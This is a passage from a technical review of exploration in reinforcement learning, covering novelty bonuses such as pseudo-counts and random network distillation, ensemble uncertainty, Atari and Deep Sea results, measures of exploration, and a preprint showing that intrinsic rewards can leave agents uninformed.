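The handcrafted model fails because its single estimate can change at only one speed. Suppose a new picture's estimate starts 0.4 too high, and each outcome moves it a fifth of the way towards the reward. After three tries, about 0.2 of the initial 0.4 remains. If the monkey's interest in new pictures actually halves with each try, only 0.05 should remain. Faster learning would fix this, but it would also make the effect of ordinary rewards fade too quickly. The fitted learning rate is therefore a compromise, and Kasenberg and colleagues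 found that the model consistently underestimated how strongly monkeys prefer a picture when it first appears.

This contradicts the optimistic initial values in the two human brain studies. Monkeys and people may differ, or the human studies may have favoured optimism because their alternatives were too limited. The improvement in the monkey data was real but small. For the programs the search selected only for prediction, the average probability assigned to the monkeys' actual choices rose by about half a percentage point.

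Kasenberg and colleagues caution that the programs are candidate hypotheses and may not match what the brain does. The name "novelty trace" needs the same caution, because the monkeys' task doesn't separate novelty from uncertainty and the trace could just as well represent uncertainty. Bringing back familiar pictures with new odds, as the casino task does, would show whether the trace starts high again, as it should if it represents uncertainty.

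## Atari games: measuring novelty in large state spaces

In the casino task, an experimenter can measure novelty by counting how often each machine has appeared, because the same machines keep coming back. An agent that learns a video game from the images on the screen rarely sees the same image twice, so a simple count doesn't work. Researchers have invented substitutes for the count and used them to reward agents for exploring during training. An auditor can read the formulas for these substitutes in the code, but still has to work out whether they measure novelty, uncertainty or something else.

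Much of this research used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Points are rare, so an agent that learns only from its score gets very little feedback. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

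In an environment with few states, the usual way to encourage exploration is a bonus such as $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, $N(s)$ is almost always zero. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) shrank each image to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, but that still allows $8^{1764}$ images, or about $10^{1593}$. Moving a creature one pixel to the left makes a new image. Nearly every image therefore gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't guide the agent.

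### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which can be above zero for a new screen if it resembles earlier ones. They computed it from a density model, a program that learns from the screens so far and assigns a probability to each screen. Their model predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, so a new screen made of familiar parts gets a fairly high probability.

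The model first assigns the current screen $x$ a probability $\rho(x)$. It then trains on that screen once and assigns it a new probability, $\rho'(x)$. The pseudo-count $\hat N$ and the total $\hat n$ are the counts that would have produced both probabilities:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\hat N(x)}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'(x)=\frac{\hat N(x)+1}{\hat n+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N(x)=\frac{\rho(x)\,(1-\rho'(x))}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}.$$

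If the model simply counts screens, and $x$ made up 2 of the first 100, its probability is 0.02 before the model trains on $x again and 3/101 = 0.0297 after, and the formula returns 2. Real screens have tiny probabilities, so the pseudo-count depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It is about ½ if training on a screen once triples its probability, and about 100 if training raises the probability by 1%.

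The agent then receives an intrinsic reward, one that its own learning system computes, of

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(x)+0.01}}.$$

This is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of zero, 0.07 for ½ and 0.005 for 100.

The formula fails if training on a screen lowers that screen's probability. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model's rate of learning has to decay over time. If a model always moves its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest screen, a screen that the agent sees half the time has a pseudo-count of about 50, whether the agent has seen it a thousand times or a million.

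Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-count in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. A scripted player alternated between waiting at the bottom and walking up. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real count. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the two situations look partly alike. By the end, the chicken had been at the bottom about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers and had a different ratio. An auditor could use them to rank these situations by novelty, but not to tell how many times each one occurred.

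In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames (screen images), while the same agent without it had visited two. Bellemare and colleagues read the room number from the game's memory, which the agent couldn't see. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

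### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, needs no density model. It uses two neural networks that turn a screen into a list of numbers. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $\hat f$, with weights θ, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to reproduce the target's output. The intrinsic reward is the error that remains:

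$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\lVert \hat f(s;\theta)-f(s)\rVert^2.$$

If the target outputs (1, −2) for a screen and the predictor outputs (0.5, −1), the reward is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Once the predictor has trained on similar screens and outputs (0.9, −1.9), the reward is 0.02. The target's numbers are useful only because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

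They then compared agents in six games where points are hard to find. One agent had no bonus, one had RND, and one earned its bonus from errors in predicting the next screen:

| Game | No bonus | RND | Next-screen error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
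| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The RND agents learned from 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent, and used a different learning algorithm. Their higher score in Montezuma's Revenge is therefore not evidence that RND measures novelty better. One of Burda and colleagues' runs visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500, but most agents failed to finish the level. The last two doors require two keys, so the player has to save keys instead of opening nearer doors that give points immediately. The bonus for new rooms was too small to make up for those lost points.

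Unusually, Burda and colleagues trained their RND agents to estimate future game reward and future intrinsic reward separately, so an auditor can see how much each contributes to a situation's estimated value. But they trained the policy on the sum of the two, so its weights don't necessarily separate them.

These scores are now out of date. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) cites a score of 400,000 for Go-Explore, an agent from 2019. Go-Explore keeps a record of places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The 2019 version returned by restoring a saved game state instead of playing its way back, which is harder.

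### What counts as new

When an agent keeps a separate record for each state and action, a count bonus reasonably approximates uncertainty. If rewards vary around their average with standard deviation σ, the uncertainty about the average after $N$ tries is about $\sigma/\sqrt N$, which shrinks at the same rate as the bonus. Both are half as large after four tries as after one, and a tenth as large after a hundred. Even with separate records, the match is imperfect because σ can differ between states with equal counts. Bellemare and colleagues' bonus also counts screens rather than actions, so an untried action in a familiar place earns a bonus only if it leads somewhere unfamiliar.

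Novelty matches uncertainty much less closely when a neural network estimates the values, because learning in one state changes the estimates for others. The network may already estimate a new screen's value accurately, with little uncertainty, because the screen resembles old ones. The value of a familiar screen can also remain uncertain. Bellemare and colleagues note that their agent's value network learned much more slowly than the density model. The bonus could therefore fade while the value estimates were still poor.

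What counts as new depends on the representation, the form in which a program stores and compares screens. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) gives an example from the game Q*bert. When the background changed colour, which hardly matters to a person, the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, so almost every state received nearly the same bonus. The agent scored lower than it did without a bonus.

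A representation can also miss differences that matter. Go-Explore groups screens into hand-designed cells and treats a cell as new if the agent hasn't reached it before. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) point out in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* that in Montezuma's Revenge, including whether the player holds a key in the representation increases exploration by several orders of magnitude. Without that detail, Go-Explore treats a room the same whether or not the player has a key, although the key opens new routes. Their method learns its representation from experience and directs the agent to places with few similar observations. This removes the need for hand-designed cells, but what counts as similar changes as the network learns.

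RND also has a representation, which is implicit in how its networks generalise. Burda and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, its error estimates the uncertainty of an ensemble of networks trained to predict zero for every screen. This is different from uncertainty about the game's rewards, so a screen can have a high RND error even if the agent can predict its reward exactly.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus behave more like a count by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of using a fixed value. It also analyses mathematically how the bonus declines, treating the distributions for different states as independent. But a neural network produces these distributions, so similar states may get similar ones.

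### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensemble disagreement is a more direct measure of uncertainty about value. Several networks learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of experience. Their estimates should agree closely only where they have enough relevant data. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) describes agents that use the mean and standard deviation of the networks' value estimates in a UCB rule. If five networks value an action at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. With a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, the action scores 7, so the agent prefers it to one that all five networks value at 6.

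*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) describes an agent whose network has ten output branches, each with its own value estimates. The agent follows one branch for a whole episode, much as a Thompson sampler acts on one draw from its beliefs. On 49 Atari games, it reached human performance about 30% faster on average than the same kind of agent with epsilon-greedy exploration, though its peak scores were similar.

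Networks can also agree about rooms the agent has never seen. If the agent has never found a reward, every network may predict that all actions are worth zero, even in those rooms. Burda and colleagues describe a remedy that adds a different fixed random function to each network, so that the networks disagree until data makes their estimates converge. However, networks that share layers tend to generalise alike and can still make the same mistake.

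The networks in an ensemble can also disagree for reasons that more exploration wouldn't fix, such as training that hasn't converged. The estimate of disagreement is noisy too. With ten independent networks and roughly normal estimates, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 24%. An auditor can check the measure in a small task with a known answer by training the ensemble on increasing numbers of outcomes of an option and comparing the spread of its estimates with that of the exact belief.

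### The noisy television

An agent that earns its bonus from errors in predicting the next screen can get stuck watching something random, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television shows 1 or 0 at random, with equal chances. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. Once the bonus for everything else falls below 0.25, watching television earns the most. The agent already knows the odds, so its bonus comes entirely from the randomness of the outcomes.

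RND avoids this case because its predictor has to reproduce the target's output for the current screen, and that output never changes. With only two television pictures, the error soon falls close to zero. The predictions in an ensemble also converge on the average, 0.5, so the disagreement disappears although each prediction is still wrong. Static is harder for RND because the picture never repeats exactly, so the error falls only as far as the predictor can generalise from one burst of static to the next.

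Burda and colleagues found a real case of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge. When they changed RND to predict the next screen and kept the rest of the method the same, the agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored 400. The game emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one, a common way to stop agents from memorising move sequences. Near a doorway, the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next, so each crossing gave it a bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

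Once the agents with ordinary RND had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An auditor who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the agent was seeking danger, when it could simply be seeking rare screens. Fixing the television problem also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what it needs, since maximising a novelty bonus can provably leave it uninformed.

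### Comparing the bonuses with epsilon-greedy

Scores in Montezuma's Revenge had risen steadily by 2018, but researchers had changed the learning algorithms and the amount of training as well as the bonuses. To separate these effects, Taïga and colleagues, who first presented their results in 2020, added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames. They compared two pseudo-count methods (CTS and PixelCNN, named after their density models), RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). ICM rewards errors in predicting features of the next screen, which are chosen to capture what the agent can influence. The baseline used epsilon-greedy exploration without a bonus.

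In Montezuma's Revenge, RND did no better than the two older pseudo-counts. All three scored about 5,000 points, far above epsilon-greedy. In the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore and having sparse rewards, epsilon-greedy matched the exploration bonuses, except in Gravitar, where it clearly beat them. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others.

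The ranking by score after 50 million frames, a quarter of the full training, depends heavily on the game. NoisyNets, another comparison method, adds learned noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 | 96 |
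| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 | 904 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 | 64 |

Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games to check whether they had tuned the bonuses too closely to Montezuma's Revenge, but the overall result stayed the same. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge. They left out some of the original papers' additions to the bonuses, such as RND's separate value estimates, so their results are more about the bonuses than the complete agents.

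One possible explanation is that Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often than ordinary ones. It may therefore learn many times from a reward it rarely finds, and have less need of a bonus that leads it back to that reward. The label "hard to explore" was also based on the failures of an older, weaker agent.

A score reflects both how well an agent explores and how well it learns from what it finds. When Bellemare and colleagues removed a change to the learning rule that was unrelated to the bonus, their agent still explored far more than the one without a bonus, but its score soon collapsed. An auditor who looked only at the final score would have missed the exploration. An auditor could also overestimate how well an agent explores from its score. The pseudo-count agent averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames, while Burda and colleagues' agent without a bonus averaged 2,497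 after nearly forty times as many.

### Measuring exploration directly

Coverage is the share of reachable states that an agent has visited. In Bellemare and colleagues' comparison, the agent visited 15 of 24 rooms (63%) with the bonus and 8% without it. Measuring coverage requires deciding what counts as a state and knowing which states are reachable, which is easy for rooms but hard for screens. Researchers use similar scores for language-model agents.

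Coverage doesn't reveal how an agent divided its time. Entropy does:

$$H=-\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$. An agent that spends equal time in four rooms has an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible for four rooms. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17, although its coverage is also complete. Low entropy isn't always a fault, since an agent that has found the best route should use it. Entropy also gives full credit for visits from which the agent learns nothing.

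Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, tested measures that an auditor can compute from recorded data after training. They generated artificial data in a 25-dimensional space, for example from one spreading cluster or two clusters moving apart. They knew how a sensible measure should change in each case, and three existing measures failed to change as expected.

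The bin count is the share of equal-sized boxes in the space that contain data. In 25 dimensions, cutting each dimension in half gives $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, boxes, so almost every data point can have a box to itself. Even a tiny cluster in the middle of the space straddles all the cuts, so its points fall into almost as many boxes as points spread over the whole space.

Another measure is the average side length of the smallest box around all the data. It quickly reaches its maximum, and two clusters in opposite corners score highly even though everything between them is empty. The nuclear norm adds up the variances along all dimensions, which rewards extremes. On a line from 0 to 1, evenly spread points have a variance of 0.083. If half the points are at 0 and half at 1, the variance is 0.25, so an agent that visited only the ends appears to have explored three times as much.

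Hollenstein and colleagues proposed comparing the data with a uniform distribution over the space:

$$X=-D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,Q)-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,U),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,ds.$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution, $Q$ is the distribution of the visited states, and $p$ and $q$ are densities. The measure, called uniform relative entropy, is zero for perfectly even coverage and negative otherwise. For the four rooms, with sums in place of integrals, the agent that divides its time equally scores 0 and the one that stays mostly in one room scores −3.29.

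In practice, one has to estimate the density of visited states from the distances between data points, and the result depends on the estimator. One estimator correctly gave a lower exploration score when points piled up against the edges of the space. Another did better when two clusters moved far apart. Hollenstein and colleagues did not test trained agents, so it is unclear how well the measure would work on real training data.

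Uniform coverage is also a poor target for raw images, because almost all possible screens look like television static. To use the measure on Montezuma's Revenge, an auditor would first have to choose how to describe each game state, using features such as the player's position, the room and the keys held. This choice affects the audit just as it affects a novelty bonus.

If an agent switches between an explore mode and an exploit mode, an auditor can also measure how it spreads its exploration over time. Pîslar and colleagues recorded the share of steps in explore mode and the length of each exploratory period in seven Atari games. The share alone didn't predict the score. In one comparison, two agents each explored 10% of the time, and the one that explored when recent rewards had differed from its estimates learned better than the one that explored at regular intervals. An auditor can't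 record these measurements for a policy without labelled modes.

### Deep Sea

Deep Sea is a small grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns that tests whether an agent can explore over many steps. The agent starts in the top left corner. Every move takes it down one row and either left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right all $N$ times. In the standard version, each move to the right also gives a small negative reward, so an agent that hasn't found the large reward learns to go left.

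An agent that chooses uniformly at random goes right each time with probability ½, so its chance of finding the reward in one episode is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^N=2^{-N}.$$

If an agent must go right at all $N$ steps to succeed, choosing actions uniformly at random gives it a 1 in 1,024 chance for $N$ = 10 and about 1 in a million for $N$ = 20. Epsilon-greedy does even worse once the agent has learned to go left. With ε = 0.1, it goes right only 5% of the time, so its chance for $N$ = 10 is about 1 in 10 trillion. An agent that systematically seeks out new cells has only 55 to visit in that grid, and 3,240 when $N$ = 80.

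An auditor can increase $N$, keep everything else the same, and watch how quickly the training time grows. If it doubles with each extra row, the agent is probably finding the reward by chance. The test doesn't separate novelty from uncertainty, because an unvisited cell is both new and uncertain.

A good result doesn't prove that the agent used either. If the same action moves right everywhere, an agent that picks one action at random and repeats it $N$ times finds the reward half the time, whatever the size of the grid. To rule this out, the auditor can randomly assign the two actions to left and right in each cell, so that repeating an action has only a $2^{-N}$ chance of success. This matters for interpreting recent results, such as Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis's report of an agent that solved Deep Sea up to about $N$ = 80, while the best competing methods, including ensembles, struggled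 beyond 60. The agent imitated an earlier method that commits to a course of action for a random number of steps.

### The same measure used in two ways

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also propose a different use for uncertainty. Instead of adding it to the reward, their method, ADEU, uses it to set how far actions vary around the current policy:

$$a\sim D\big(\pi(s),\,g(f(s))\big).$$

The agent samples its action $a$ from a distribution $D$ centred on the policy's choice $\pi(s)$, with a spread set by the uncertainty measure $f(s)$, rescaled by $g$. It does almost exactly what it has learned in familiar situations and tries more varied actions in unfamiliar ones. This is random exploration that depends on uncertainty, whereas a bonus produces directed exploration.

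They tested both uses on simulated robots that learn to move. The table gives average rewards over 15 runs:

| Robot | Constant noise | RND sets noise | RND as bonus | Ensemble sets noise | Ensemble as bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 564 | 745 | 1 | 413 | 355 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 10 | 293 | 245 |
| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | −2,658 | 1,134 | 585 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 85 | 512 | 89 |

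The RND error worked well for setting the noise but badly as a bonus. Part of the difference could come from a poorly chosen bonus size. Another plausible cause is that in several of these tasks the episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent that seeks unfamiliar positions keeps ending its practice early. An auditor who knows only that an agent "uses RND" therefore can't predict how it will explore.

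Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis deliberately leave the definition of uncertainty open. Their measures of uncertainty include both RND's error, which they treat as a measure of how often the agent has visited a state, and the ensemble's disagreement about value. In the terms used here, RND's error is closer to novelty. Noise set by RND did best for Walker2d and Hopper, where noise set by the ensemble did worse than constant noise. Noise set by the ensemble did best for Ant and Humanoid.

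## The alarm environment: rewards for novelty that leave the agent uninformed

When a trained agent explores poorly, the cause may be its intrinsic reward or its training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a preprint from October 2026, isolates the effect of the reward by assuming that the agent maximises it perfectly. Even then, several well-known intrinsic rewards lead the agent to pass up information it could have gained with a single action.

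### One choice at startup

A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses to inspect or play, and it can't undo this choice. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. Later steps alternate between the display and the alarm. At an alarm step, the agent sees whether the alarm is ringing, whichever choice it made.

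At a display step, a playing agent sees a digit and a colour. It sets the digit by pressing one of two buttons, and a fair coin sets the colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it learns nothing from the display. It doesn't know whether or when the alarm will ring.

Every observation is one of four labels. Labels 0 and 1 are the digit 0 in its two colours, and labels 2 and 3 are the digit 1. At an alarm step, 0 means silence and 1 means the alarm is ringing.

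### Exploration as evidence

The preprint's criterion compares the evidence in two agents' histories. One policy explores at least as well as another if the second agent's history can be simulated using only the first agent's history, coin flips and the known rules. The simulation must work without knowing which world is real, where a world is one complete way the machine might behave. In every possible world, the simulated history must have the same probabilities as the second agent's real history.

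Anyone with an inspecting agent's history can simulate a playing agent's history exactly by flipping coins for the colours, filling in the digits that the playing agent's buttons would have produced, and copying the alarm observations.

The reverse is impossible, because the forger would have to supply the answer that inspection gives. Suppose a playing agent has watched the alarm stay silent for 1,000 steps. Its history is the same whether the alarm never rings or rings at step 1,001, so the forger must write "it will ring" with the same probability $q$ in both worlds. The error is $q$ if the alarm never rings and $1-q$ if it does, so it is at least ½ in one of the two worlds. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later still.

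In symbols, let $E$ be the history that the forger has and $T$ the history to be faked. Their distributions in world $Q$ are $E(Q)$ and $T(Q)$, and $G$ is the forger's method. The error is

$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\,\sup_Q\, d_{\text{TV}}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big),$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The formula takes the best method and tests it in the world where it does worst. Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every length $n$,

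$$\inf_{t}\,\delta\big(K_{\pi,t},K_{\rho,n}\big)=0,$$

where $K_{\pi,t}$ is π's history after $t$ steps. The agent may therefore take as long as it likes to collect the evidence. A policy that inspects with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$ in faking the inspection, however long it runs.

Judging agents by the worst case matters a great deal here. For rewards that need a prior, the prior assigns probability ½ to "never", ¼ to a ring at the first alarm step, ⅛ to a ring at the second, and so on. After ten silent alarm steps, the probability of a later ring is 1/1,025. Anyone who trusts this prior would consider the playing agent well informed by then, although its error under the criterion is still ½. An inspecting agent also permanently loses control of the display, but the criterion gives no credit for that control.

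### Counts, surprise and control

The count bonus pays for labels that the agent has rarely seen. The preprint applies Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count formula to a model that simply counts labels, so the bonus for a label seen $N$ times before is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. The first four sightings pay 1, 0.707, 0.577 and 0.5. Here is one possible start for each kind of agent, if the alarm stays silent and the playing agent keeps pressing the button for digit 1:

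| Step | Label when inspecting | Bonus | Label when playing | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, startup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, display | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, alarm | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, display | 0 | 0.577 | 3 | 1 |
| 5, alarm | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 6, display | 0 | 0.447 | 2 | 0.707 |
| Total | | 4.23 | | 5.41 |

After inspection, nearly every observation is a 0, so the bonus soon shrinks. Over 64 steps, an inspecting agent earns at most about 16.4, while an agent that always presses the button for digit 1 earns at least 19.5. The researchers prove that every optimal policy skips inspection at every scoring horizon of 64 steps or more. They chose 64 for convenience, and the same preference can appear at much shorter horizons. With only two steps, a playing agent can guarantee two new labels and earn 2, whereas an inspecting agent earns 1.93 on average.

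The result depends on a finite horizon. The total bonus grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so over an endless run every policy earns an infinite total and an average of zero per step. All policies, including the one that inspects, therefore rank equally whether the objective is the total or the average bonus.

Measuring coverage in an audit would have the same flaw as the bonus. A playing agent can see all four labels and an inspecting agent sees at most three, but the fourth label carries no information about the alarm.

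Surprise rewards are given for observations that the agent's forecast made improbable. One version gives $-\log_2 q$ bits for an observation with forecast probability $q$. Both choices give 2 bits at startup, because all four labels are equally likely. After that, as in the noisy-television problem, a playing agent receives 1 bit for the colour of the display at every display step, while a blank display gives no reward.

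An agent also earns more reward by not knowing whether the alarm can ring. At the first alarm step, a playing agent expects a ring with probability ¼ and earns 0.81 bits on average. An inspecting agent earns only 0.5 bits on average, because half the time it already knows that the alarm will never ring. Playing is therefore at least as good at every step, and every best policy skips inspection for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The same holds for a second version of the reward, $-q$.

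Empowerment rewards control, measured as how much information an agent's choice of actions could transmit to a later observation. At a display step, a playing agent can transmit 1 bit by choosing the digit. It can transmit nothing at an alarm step, or at any step once the display is off. A policy that inspects with probability $s$ therefore averages $(1-s)/2$ bits per step, and the policies that maximize empowerment never inspect. This reflects a difference of purpose more than a defect in empowerment, since an agent that inspects does give up control.

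The preprint also examines the entropy of an agent's state visits, which the previous section described as a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its time. In a separate three-state example, the agent is in one of two possible worlds and has two actions. One action reveals which world it is in by moving it to a different state in each world. The other moves it to one of the same two states by a coin flip. In either world, the revealing action always leads to the same state, while the coin flip spreads visits evenly between the two states over many runs. An agent following the policy with the highest entropy therefore always flips the coin and learns nothing about which world it is in.

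### Rewards for changing one's mind

Other intrinsic rewards pay when the agent's beliefs about the possible worlds change. If an observation changes the probability of world $Q$ from $q(Q)$ to $p(Q)$, the four rewards in the preprint are

$$\sum_Q p(Q)\log_2\frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)},\quad \sum_Q\big(p(Q)-q(Q)\big)^2,\quad \sum_Q\big(\sqrt{p(Q)}-\sqrt{q(Q)}\big)^2,\quad \sum_Q|p(Q)-q(Q)|.$$

The four rewards are called information, Brier, Hellinger and absolute. None of them gives the agent anything for looking at the coloured display, because the display doesn't change the agent's beliefs. All four lead the agent to inspect the alarm whenever later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

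Without discounting, the information reward no longer favours inspection. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection removes 1 bit at once and the alarm steps remove the other over time, but watching the alarm alone eventually removes both. Every policy therefore has the same information total of 2 bits and the same Brier total of ⅔. These totals average over the prior, and the worlds in which a playing agent remains uninformed become too improbable to affect the average.

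The Hellinger and absolute rewards have a different fault, which appears in an example with sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four bits. One action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
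| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward adds up every change in the agent's beliefs, so it can be larger when the agent learns in small steps, even if the agent ends up knowing less. Suppose each of 16 worlds starts with probability 1/16. If the agent learns everything at once, one probability rises by 15/16 and fifteen fall by 1/16 each, so the reward is 30/16, or about 1.88. If it learns one bit, eight probabilities rise by 1/16 and eight fall by 1/16, so the reward is 1. The second and third bits also give 1 each, so learning three bits one at a time gives a total of 3, more than learning all four at once. On average, the information and Brier totals depend only on the beliefs at the start and the end.

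### When information rewards succeed

One policy strictly improves on another if its history is enough to simulate the other's, but not vice versa. Undiscounted information and Brier totals provably increase with every strict improvement when the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each of them a positive probability. The same is true of any total that equals the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

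The conditions limit how large the worst error can be for a given average error. If there are four equally likely worlds and a forger's average error is 0.01, the error in any one world is at most 0.04. The alarm has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so the average error can be tiny even if the error in one world is ½.

The information result extends to an infinite set of worlds if every world has positive probability, the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, and the set is compact. A set is compact if any sequence of worlds in it has a subsequence that approaches a world in the set. The set of worlds in the alarm environment isn't compact. Worlds in which the alarm rings later and later approach one in which inspection gives the answer "yes" but the alarm never rings, and that world isn't in the set.

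The researchers also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement for any set of worlds. It lists the histories that a forger might have to fake, gives each a positive weight $w_j$ with the weights adding up to 1, and subtracts the errors:

$$J_w(\pi)=1-\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi).$$

Here $\ell_j(\pi)$ is the error that remains in faking history $j$ after unlimited collection. No program can compute such a score for every policy. For example, a policy might run another program and look at the answer only if that program stops, so scoring the policy would require knowing whether the program ever stops.

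Sometimes no policy can learn everything. If an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, a policy that reads the first and a policy that reads the second can't replace each other. The criterion ranks neither above the other, and which one gets the higher score depends on the score's weights.

For an auditor, the main difficulty is listing the possible worlds. The researchers could do this because they built the alarm environment to expose these failures, but nobody has such a list for Montezuma's Revenge. The proofs also concern perfect maximisers, whereas a trained agent might inspect by accident or have learned about the alarm in earlier training runs. The count result uses a model that counts four labels, not the image model that Bellemare and colleagues trained.

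The evidence for the new approach as a practical objective is weak. In a planning study with 22 small sets of worlds, policies that minimised the average forging error over three-step histories beat Brier policies at faking the hardest four-step history in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. But the researchers designed this analysis after inspecting the cases. In an earlier test, with a standard for success fixed in advance, a related objective had no wins against Brier, five ties and five losses.

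Other researchers have had little time to check the preprint. AI systems helped with its proofs and wrote versions of them for Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formula, but not that the formula matches the reward in the original publication.

### Rewards the agent cannot see

In the alarm environment, the agent misses information because its intrinsic reward is for something else. An agent that maximises only the task's reward can also miss information if it doesn't always see that reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent receives the reward for any coin it takes, but sees the amount only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

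An agent with optimistic initial values never finds out which coin is better. Suppose it starts by valuing each coin at 1, the near coin is one step away, the far coin is ten steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. The near coin then seems worth 0.99 and the far one 0.90, so the agent takes the near coin without pushing the button. Normally, a lower reward than expected would reduce the agent's estimate. Here the agent doesn't observe the reward, so its estimate stays the same and it makes the same choice in the next episode.

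Thompson sampling has a similar problem. Both methods choose the action that would be best if some plausible account of the rewards were true. Pushing the button is never best under any such account, because an agent that knew the rewards wouldn't need to see them. The button is worth pushing only for what the agent learns from it, and the exact calculation for the bandit would include that value. Parisi and colleagues note that methods based on information gain can also choose such actions, but that the beliefs these methods need often take too much computation.

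Their own method separates exploration from estimates of reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state and finds the smallest count, $N_{\min}$. At step $t$, it explores if

$$\frac{\log t}{N_{\min}}>\bar\beta,$$

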